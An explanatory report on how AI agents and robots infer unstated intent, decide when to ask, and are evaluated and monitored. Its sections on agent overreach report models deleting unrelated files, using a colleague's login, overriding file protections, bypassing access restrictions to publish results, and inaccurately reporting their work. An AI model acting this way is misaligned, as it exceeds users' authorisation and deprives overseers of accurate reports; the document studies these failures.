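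Del Pinal and colleagues have some evidence that their models did not achieve this just by learning to refuse anything that sounds suspicious, a much simpler lesson than good conduct. They wrote the training responses according to different ethical theories, then asked the models about their beliefs. For example, a model trained on consequentialist responses to one kind of request agreed more with consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones. Good conduct therefore seems to spread in a similar way, but the evidence comes from one small model with a lot of room to improve.

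Training a model to behave well first doesn't seem to protect it against later bad training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI systems improves a model's ordinary behaviour, but all four of its models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most, though they may just have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

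## How a system works out what an instruction leaves unsaid

People leave a lot out of their instructions because they expect the listener to fill it in. A system that fills in these gaps has to guess, and sometimes it should ask instead. Even a well-trained system can misjudge what the person left out. This is a different problem from learning the wrong goal in training, which may make a system fail even if it knows what the person wants.

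### What the person says, assumes and permits

| | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Fix the failing login test" |
|---|---|---|
| What the person says | A bowl should end up in the microwave | The test should pass |
| What they take for granted | The bowl is microwave-safe and holds the food they want to heat | Users should be able to log in, so deleting the test is no good |
| What they don't authorise | Throwing away a flatmate's dinner to make room | Using a colleague's password to publish the fix |

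A system can get better at predicting what people take for granted, and a demonstration can convey some of it without words. But a correct prediction doesn't give the system permission to act. An agent may be right that the user would love to have a fix published today, but that doesn't entitle it to publish the fix using the password of a colleague who hasn't agreed.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's goals. Some were action overreach, such as phoning the airport without being asked. Others were data overreach, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Both look useful, so an agent that aims only to be helpful may well do them.

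### Inferring a goal from words and context

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal the person might have:

P(goal | instruction, context) ∝ P(instruction | goal, context) × P(goal | context)

P(goal | context) is how likely the goal was before the person spoke. P(instruction | goal, context) is how likely someone with that goal would be to use those words.

Suppose it is lunchtime, and there is a bowl of soup beside the microwave and a bowl of porridge at the far end of the worktop. Someone who wanted the soup might just say "the bowl", because the nearer one is the obvious one. Someone who wanted the porridge would probably say which bowl they meant. With invented numbers:

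| Goal | Before the instruction | Chance of saying just "the bowl" | Product | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the soup | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 90% |
| Heat the porridge | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 10% |

The words fit both bowls equally well, but the probability of soup rises from 70% to 90% because the person saw no need to say more.

### An assistant that reasons this way

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built this calculation into an assistant called CLIPS. They tested it in a simulated household and in a puzzle game where a player needs coloured keys to reach one of four gems. CLIPS works in five steps:

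1. It lists every possible goal and gives each the same starting probability.
2. For each goal, a search algorithm works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant.
3. It compares the person's moves so far with each plan.
4. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be as a partial summary of each plan.
5. CLIPS combines these probabilities and picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

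The third step assumes that people usually make sensible moves but not always the best ones:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected cost of reaching goal g after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how consistently the person chooses well. If β is 1 and two moves have expected costs of 5 and 7, the person is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to make the first.

CLIPS doesn't use its own past moves as evidence about the person's goal. If it did, it could stand still for a while and then infer that the person wanted something that required no help.

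In one household test, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that the person wants three of each. In one puzzle, the player asks for a red key but needs two red keys to reach the gem, and CLIPS picks up both.

Over 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. The average fell to 0.55 when CLIPS used only the instruction and to 0.31 when it used only the player's moves. A group of 100 people averaged 0.67. No method could score 1, because some puzzles fit several goals. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 0.29, but it received only the final picture of each puzzle, and its score is weak evidence about current models.

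CLIPS can consider every possible goal because there are few, with four gems in the game and 6 to 12 tasks in the household. Nobody can list every goal that an office assistant's user might have. CLIPS also can't ask questions, an ability that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave for future work. In one puzzle, two doors matched the player's request, and CLIPS opened the one that led to both likely gems. That was a sensible way to avoid a question, but in many tasks no single action suits every likely goal.

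### When a question is worth asking

Let L(a, g) be the loss from taking action a when the person's goal is g, and let a* be the action with the lowest expected loss. Acting on the best guess has an expected loss of

R = Σ_g P(g | instruction, context) · L(a*, g)

Now suppose a question costs c, the answer reveals the goal, and the right action has no loss. Asking then costs c in total, so the agent should ask when R > c. If the best guess is right with probability p and a wrong guess always costs L, this becomes

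(1 − p) · L > c

In the soup example, 1 − p is about 10%. Suppose a question takes 10 seconds of the person's time. If heating the wrong bowl would waste a minute, the expected loss is about 6 seconds, and the robot should heat the soup without asking. If the mistake would ruin the person's lunch break and waste an hour, the expected loss is about 6 minutes, and the robot should ask, even though its uncertainty is the same.

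The answer to a clarifying question can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that learn a user's preferences, counts every mistake as a loss of 1. An agent that always asks and follows the answer has an expected loss of κ + ε, where κ is the penalty for asking and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong is greater than κ + ε. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question can immediately affect politeness or the relationship with the user, which is harder to quantify.

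An agent can often look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats searching as a third option with its own drawbacks. Each failed search makes the next one slightly less likely to succeed, so at some point asking becomes better than searching. If the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answer, it can be better to ask straight away.

All these rules require an estimate of how likely the best guess is to be wrong. A language model can provide one, but the estimate may be very low even when the guess is wrong.

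### KnowNo and conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for handling instructions that leave something unsaid. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a limit on how often it makes mistakes.

Given an instruction, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each of the five a probability. Before using the robot, the researchers collect a calibration set of N scenarios and label the correct option in each. For scenario i, they calculate

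κᵢ = 1 − (the model's probability for the correct option)

A high score means the model gave the correct option a low probability. The researchers choose an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score q in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

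With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.8. An option then needs a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.65 and the metal bowl 0.3, both qualify and the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot puts that one in the microwave.

The method guarantees that, at least 1 − ε of the time, the options it keeps include the correct one. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 others, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401. The chance that its score is no higher than q is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold so that, with 99% probability, the guarantee holds for the set they actually have.

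None of this depends on the model's quality, since a worse model just leads to more questions. The planner needed help in 67% of kitchen scenarios with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The guarantee depends on new instructions resembling the calibration set. Suppose the robot moves from the kitchen to a workshop where "the bowl" usually means a metal tray of screws. The model might give the tray a probability of only 0.1 and the plastic bowl 0.85. The tray then falls below the cut-off, leaving only the plastic bowl, and the robot acts without asking. The guarantee is therefore least useful for the instructions that differ most from the calibration examples. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting calibration examples with the user at home. Labelling 400 single-step examples took them about an hour and a half.

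In a real office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time and completed the task 76% of the time. Without help, these figures were 62% and 51%. The completion rate is lower than the planning rate because the guarantee covers choosing a plan but not carrying it out. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly.

KnowNo limits how often the robot makes mistakes but, unlike the rule for asking, doesn't account for how serious they are, so heating the wrong soup counts the same as starting a fire.

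### How well models fill in missing details

Most deployed assistants have no such calibration and fill gaps with whatever their training has made likely. Yang, Shi and colleagues measured how well this works in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025). They collected 60 requirements people might have for explaining code, giving travel advice or describing products. They then wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, and checked whether the answers met both the stated and the omitted ones.

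Leaving a requirement out of an instruction lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6%. Still, in 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather (22.9%).

Behaviour that nobody asks for can also become less common without notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to write easily skimmed answers if the prompt didn't ask for them.

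Stating every requirement isn't a good solution either. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average rate per requirement fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. These requirements were mostly ordinary, unlike the deliberately unfamiliar constraints in IFBench. Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for the requirements worth stating and leaving out those the model met without being told. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may follow longer lists more reliably.

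### What asking recovers

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents could recover missing details by asking. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 real bug reports and feature requests, leaving out important details. Each agent worked from the full version, the shortened version, or the shortened version with a simulated user it could question.

Asking a simulated user questions raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% compared with the shortened report alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full report, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These figures may be slightly high because the simulated user was patient and cooperative, and could also say which files needed changing.

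The agents in that experiment had to ask. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues let agents choose whether to ask, most agents couldn't tell a complete report from an incomplete one. The table shows how often, in percent, they asked about a complete report (needless) and didn't ask about an incomplete one (missed). The neutral prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt said asking was critical to success.

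| Model | Needless, neutral | Missed, neutral | Needless, strong | Missed, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. When both had to ask, Claude asked about four questions per problem and Qwen about six, because Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

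Newer models still vary a lot in how often they ask for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with some information left out. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, on average, about halfway through the job, when they may already have done work that the answer made useless.

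Whether a model asks about a missing detail also depends on what is missing. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to ask questions sparingly. It asked in 94% of tasks where it was unclear what to predict and in none of the tasks with complete instructions. But when the missing detail was how to measure success, GPT-5.4 never asked under the same policy and picked a measure itself.

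*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, with 20,160 runs of current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers made the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing in 48 tasks.

- Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points. Some of these agents had stopped to ask, which was reasonable, but they received no reply.
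- Unclear context made agents use about 66,600 more tokens per run, perhaps because they had to search for the right data.
- Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points.

Some of the drop in compliance isn't the agents' fault, because they can't follow a rule they have no way of knowing. But a user who forgets to mention a limit will usually get finished work that violates it, with no sign that anything went wrong. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question the agents asked had been fully answered, they would have finished much more of the work but still broken most of the same constraints, because they hadn't asked about them.

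Training may help more than prompting. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, so the model learns when to ask. The other measures how much the reply helps:

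gain = log p(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(correct answer | conversation without it)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. A question scores zero if the reply doesn't change that probability. The method requires examples with known correct answers, which are much easier to find for factual questions than for a request to tidy someone's files.

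### When agents exceed their scope

An agent that doesn't ask about a gap in its instructions can fill it with an action the user never permitted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with harmless requests, on which agents sometimes deleted unrelated files or changed settings the user hadn't mentioned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the prompt stated the limits on what it could touch, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the prompt left those limits out. Tests that state the limits therefore don't measure whether an agent can work them out for itself.

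In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three current models continue 100 real coding sessions. A language model rated from 1 to 10 how far each continuation went beyond the user's request. The averages were low, from 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 1.53 for Kimi K3, and about 7 in 10 sessions scored 1. In a scenario where the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was accessible, the models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

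The models did worse in other scenarios. When a user only asked a question, such as why some code was slow, Kimi K3 treated it as a request to change something about twice as often as the next-worst model. Kimi K3 also sometimes overrode the protection on a file after a written instruction not to, whereas the other two models stopped doing so completely. Each test lasted at most three exchanges, so the results are weak evidence about jobs that run for days.

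OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case from a longer job. The company told an internal model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, its internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark the model was working on said to post results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past restrictions on outside access to publish the results. OpenAI paused access to the model, added new tests and a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

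The user had stated the limit, so the model didn't need to infer it. It had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them within bounds. Some overreach may therefore come from forgetting, which is probably easier to fix than poor judgement about what people permit.

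In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also inaccurately reported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles. OpenAI gave no failure rates in these reports, so it isn't clear how often the model overstepped.

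### Too many questions or too few

Small error rates add up over a long job. If each of an agent's 200 actions has an independent 1% chance of exceeding its scope, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If the agent also asks a needless question before 5% of its actions, it interrupts the user ten times. People who face constant questions may start approving actions without reading the questions, which then no longer protect anyone.

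The rule for asking suggests treating actions differently according to what a mistake would cost. Dividing both sides by L gives the chance of error above which the agent should ask, c / L. For a question that takes 10 seconds:

| Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| One minute | 17% |
| One hour | 0.28% |
| Two working days | 0.017% |

An agent should rename a draft without asking, since the user can easily change the name back, but it should ask before deleting the only copy of a report.

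A chance of error as small as 0.017% is very hard to estimate. With 400 calibration examples, KnowNo can't guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 401, or about 0.25%, unless it keeps every option, which means it always asks. Guaranteeing 0.017% would take nearly 6,000 examples, all similar to the cases the agent will meet. For serious or irreversible actions, a fixed requirement to get permission is more reliable than the agent's own estimate. The same is true for anything that belongs to someone else, whatever the agent thinks the owner would say.

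A fixed requirement helps only if it covers the right actions, and a list that is too broad brings back the constant interruptions. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning them to interrupt less.

Users can avoid many of these questions by stating the important limits at the start. This worked for Claude Code in Qu and colleagues' tests and for two of the three models in Lim and Neo's. Models follow each requirement less well as the list grows, so it makes sense to include limits like "don't touch the customer database" and leave out what the models would do anyway, like "start with a short summary".

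## How much a test says about instructions nobody has tried

Before people let a robot or an agent act without asking permission, they need to know how often it will go wrong. Testers estimate this from a small sample of trials, so the estimate is uncertain. It is even more uncertain if the trials differ from what people will ask for later.

### What 20 trials support

Suppose a robot puts the carrot on the plate in 16 of 20 trials. Its success rate in the test is 80%, but a robot that succeeds 70% or 90% of the time in the long run could easily get the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the data reasonably well. For k successes in n independent trials, the lower end is the rate p at which k or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

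Σⱼ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, with j running from k to n

The upper end comes from the same calculation for k or fewer successes.

| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |

A second robot that succeeds in 12 of 20 trials has an interval from 36% to 81%. This overlaps so much with the first robot's interval that the test is weak evidence about which robot is better.

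A robot that passes every trial in a test may still fail sometimes. If its failure rate is f, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 15% after 20 trials and 1% after 300. To show that an agent deletes the wrong file less than once in 10,000 requests, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

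### Why repeated trials count for less

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If all 20 take place in one kitchen, they share whatever makes that kitchen easy or hard. Trials that share a wording have the same problem. Another thousand trials of π0.5 with "switch on the stove" would give a very precise success rate for that phrase, but no information about "switch on the hot plate", which π0.5 nearly always failed to carry out in Watts and Cui's simulations.

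A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a grouped sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, such as a kitchen or a phrase. The correlation ρ is 0 if trials in a group are no more alike than trials from different groups, and 1 if all trials in a group turn out the same way. With 20 trials split evenly among four kitchens and a ρ of 0.5, n_eff is about 6.7, and the margin of error is about 1.7 times as large as the simple calculation gives.

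The correlation between runs on the same task, ρ, can be high in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, ρ would be about 0.67. METR runs each task six times, and those six runs would give about as much information as 1.4 runs on different tasks.

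### What a new distribution takes away

Even a large set of independent trials supports a claim only about requests like the ones in the test. Ben-David, Blitzer and Crammer (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do elsewhere. It applies to any classifier h, from a set of possible classifiers H, that sorts things into two classes:

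ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the error rate in the new situations, called the target.
- ε_S(h) is the error rate in the situations it learned from, called the source.
- ½ · d_HΔH(S, T) measures how different the two are. It is the largest change, between source and target, in how often any two classifiers in H disagree.
- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any one classifier in H can achieve. It is small if a single rule works well in both.

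Suppose a robot has to decide which objects are plates. In training, all the plates are white and nothing else is. H contains only two rules, "white things are plates" and the correct one. They agree on every object in training but disagree on 60% of the objects in a new kitchen with blue plates and white cups, so the difference term is 0.6. Both rules have a source error of zero, and λ is zero because the correct rule works in both kitchens. The bound on the error rate in the new kitchen is therefore 60% for both rules, although the colour rule gets 60% of the objects wrong and the correct rule gets none wrong.

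A developer can estimate the source error with ordinary tests. Estimating the difference term requires examples from the target, such as a log of last month's requests, but not their correct answers. Estimating λ requires the correct answers too, and people usually just assume that it is small. Neither term can be estimated for instructions nobody has written yet, because there are no examples. Last month's requests can stand in for next month's only if people keep asking for similar things.

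*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives another version of the bound, with separate terms for changes in the inputs and changes in the right answer to the same input. The second kind of change matters for instructions because "put it back where it belongs" can call for different movements in two kitchens that look identical. This version adds twice the total variation distance between the inputs, a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. Once the distance reaches 0.5, the bound allows an error rate of 100% and is useless.

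Both bounds describe the worst case, and a broadly trained model may do much better. They also concern classifiers, whereas a robot takes a long series of actions, each of which affects what it sees next.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

Nobody can sample future instructions, so testers try to cover the ways those instructions might differ from the training. Gao and colleagues list 22 kinds of change in seven categories, one for each combination of changed images, words and movements. They tested open-source models on 13 of the 22 kinds, using 55 variations on four kitchen tasks.

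Gao and colleagues calculated how closely models' results on different kinds of change were correlated, to see whether testers could check a few kinds and infer the rest. Within a category, the average correlation was 0.84 for changes to images alone and 0.87 for changes to both words and movements. For changes to words alone it was −0.07, so a model that handled synonyms well wasn't especially likely to understand "the orange object". Between categories the average was 0.02, so the results don't suggest that a robot that copes with a new tablecloth will also cope with a new phrase. The correlations come from only a few models and are imprecise.

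Gao and colleagues ran five trials per condition for each model, so they had to pool conditions to compare designs, and even then they could miss large effects. A model with a language backbone of 7 billion weights succeeded on 35% of wording changes, compared with 18% for one with 0.5 billion. They conclude that larger language models bring only limited benefits, partly because this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.104). But the larger model's success rate was nearly double, and the test was too small to conclude that size matters little.

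The taxonomy also lists each change separately, while an ordinary request may involve a new phrase, a new object and a new room together. The 22 kinds of change form 231 pairs, so testing each pair five times would take 1,155 trials for a single task and model. The researchers drew their list from problems identified in earlier work, so it may leave out changes nobody has thought of.

### Letting testers choose the tasks

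Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, took the opposite approach and let people at seven universities test whatever they liked. A server assigned each tester two policies at random without naming them. The tester arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, ran both policies from nearly the same starting position, scored their progress from 0 to 100, and chose the better one. The testers made 612 comparisons among seven policies, with hundreds of different instructions.

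A common way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. This calculation treats every comparison as equally informative, even though a task that is far too easy or far too hard for both policies doesn't show which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore also estimated how difficult the tasks were from the testers' preferences alone.

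To check the ranking, testers ran the other five policies on every task too, for a total of 4,284 runs. RoboArena's ranking matched these results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But the extra runs used the same tasks and scenes as the comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage over the conventional test. A new set of tasks would have been a fairer check.

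A high rank doesn't mean a policy usually succeeds. In one comparison, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver as instructed, and the tester preferred the one that left the cloth near a banana. The testers were robotics researchers using one type of robot arm, so the instructions they chose may not resemble what people would ask for at home.

Testers who were free to choose their own instructions did come up with some revealing ones. According to a summary that a language model wrote from the testers' notes, the strongest policy moved when told to do "absolutely nothing". This is only an anecdote, but the instruction is a good test of responsiveness because a robot that moves regardless of what it is told will fail it.

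### Has the model met the test before?

A test meant to measure performance on new instructions will overstate it if some of its items were in the training data. Suppose 30% of the items were, and the model gets all of those right but only 40% of the others. It scores 58% overall. If testers can identify the items that were in the training data, they can leave them out and get the 40% score for new instructions.

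FLAN's developers searched the training data for text that matched the test examples and found no systematic drop in scores when they excluded the matches. This suggests that copied text did not inflate the scores, but a search for matching words can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

Robot recordings are harder to check, since two clips can show nearly the same movement under different labels. The air-fryer dispute began with such clips. METR tries to prevent the problem by keeping some tasks private and requiring the companies that run open models for it to keep no data.

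### How reliable does it have to be?

A single success rate also hides how much depends on the length of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's answer to this, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which can be written as

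P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human's time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The forum post *tdko's shortform* gave the model's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.81, and the same curve gives horizons for higher success rates.

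| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (calculated) |

The last two rows illustrate the curve and aren't measurements. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks had a faulty scorer that rejected correct work, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

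In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives the model's 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons were the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about 3 hours. So the model could be said to handle two days' work or a morning's, depending on whether the user can accept failure half the time or one time in five.

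The interval is wide partly because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it had already written in its *February 2026 progress report* that it needed longer ones. The choice of analysis also affects the estimates. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. By mid-August 2026, METR's chart had no entry newer than Mythos Preview.

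These horizons mostly concern software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Three orders of magnitude below 16 hours is about one minute.

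METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, so they test competence much more than the ability to work out what someone left unsaid. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

### Detecting failure while the robot is working

Even if tests can't establish how a robot will handle a new instruction, a monitor might stop the robot when it starts to fail. *SAFE* (2025) presents a small network that reads a VLA's internal activations and produces a failure score at each step. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs, labelled only by how they ended. When the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or calls for help.

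ROC-AUC measures how well the detector's score separates failures from successes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks that weren't in the detector's training, the best version averaged 78%. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, no method did better than 64%.

The researchers also had to remove a shortcut from one of their tests. The LIBERO simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longer, and a detector that only measured how long a run lasted would have looked perfect. So they compared the runs of each task at the same point in time.

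A score of 64% is too low for most uses. Suppose a detector of roughly that quality catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm in 35% of successful runs. If the robot fails one time in ten, 1,000 runs will produce 60 correct alarms and 315 false ones, and people will soon ignore the alarms.

*SAFE* sets its threshold with conformal prediction, as KnowNo does, but here the guarantee limits false alarms during successful runs and doesn't cover missed failures. On new tasks, where the guarantee may not hold, false alarms exceeded the intended limit in three of the five sets of tests.

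*SAFE* describes failures such as freezing, shaking, dropping an object or missing a grasp. In simulation, one VLA's failed runs mostly involved unstable movements, and their activations fell in the same region even across different tasks. A robot that smoothly puts the blue cube on the blue plate after being told to use the green one shows none of these signs. Its activations may look much like those of a successful run, because the policy is carrying out a familiar task in the usual way. In LIBERO-CF, policies made this kind of substitution more often than they succeeded.

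This argument is limited because the detector also caught robots that missed an object and then smoothly went through the motions of putting it down, so it responds to more than clumsy movement. It might learn to recognise when a robot is pursuing the wrong goal if its training included enough such runs and the activations still carried information about the instruction. But if a policy has largely stopped using the instruction, its activations may contain little evidence of the mismatch.

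A separate vision-language model could compare the scene with the instruction and detect that the cube is on the wrong plate. It would be slower, and it could misread an unclear request the same way as the robot.

Without such a check, a monitor changes the mix of failures that go undetected. Suppose that, of every 100 failures, the robot fumbles in 60 and competently pursues the wrong goal in 40, and that the monitor catches 80% of the fumbles but only 10% of the wrong-goal failures. It misses 48 failures, and 36 of them are wrong-goal failures.
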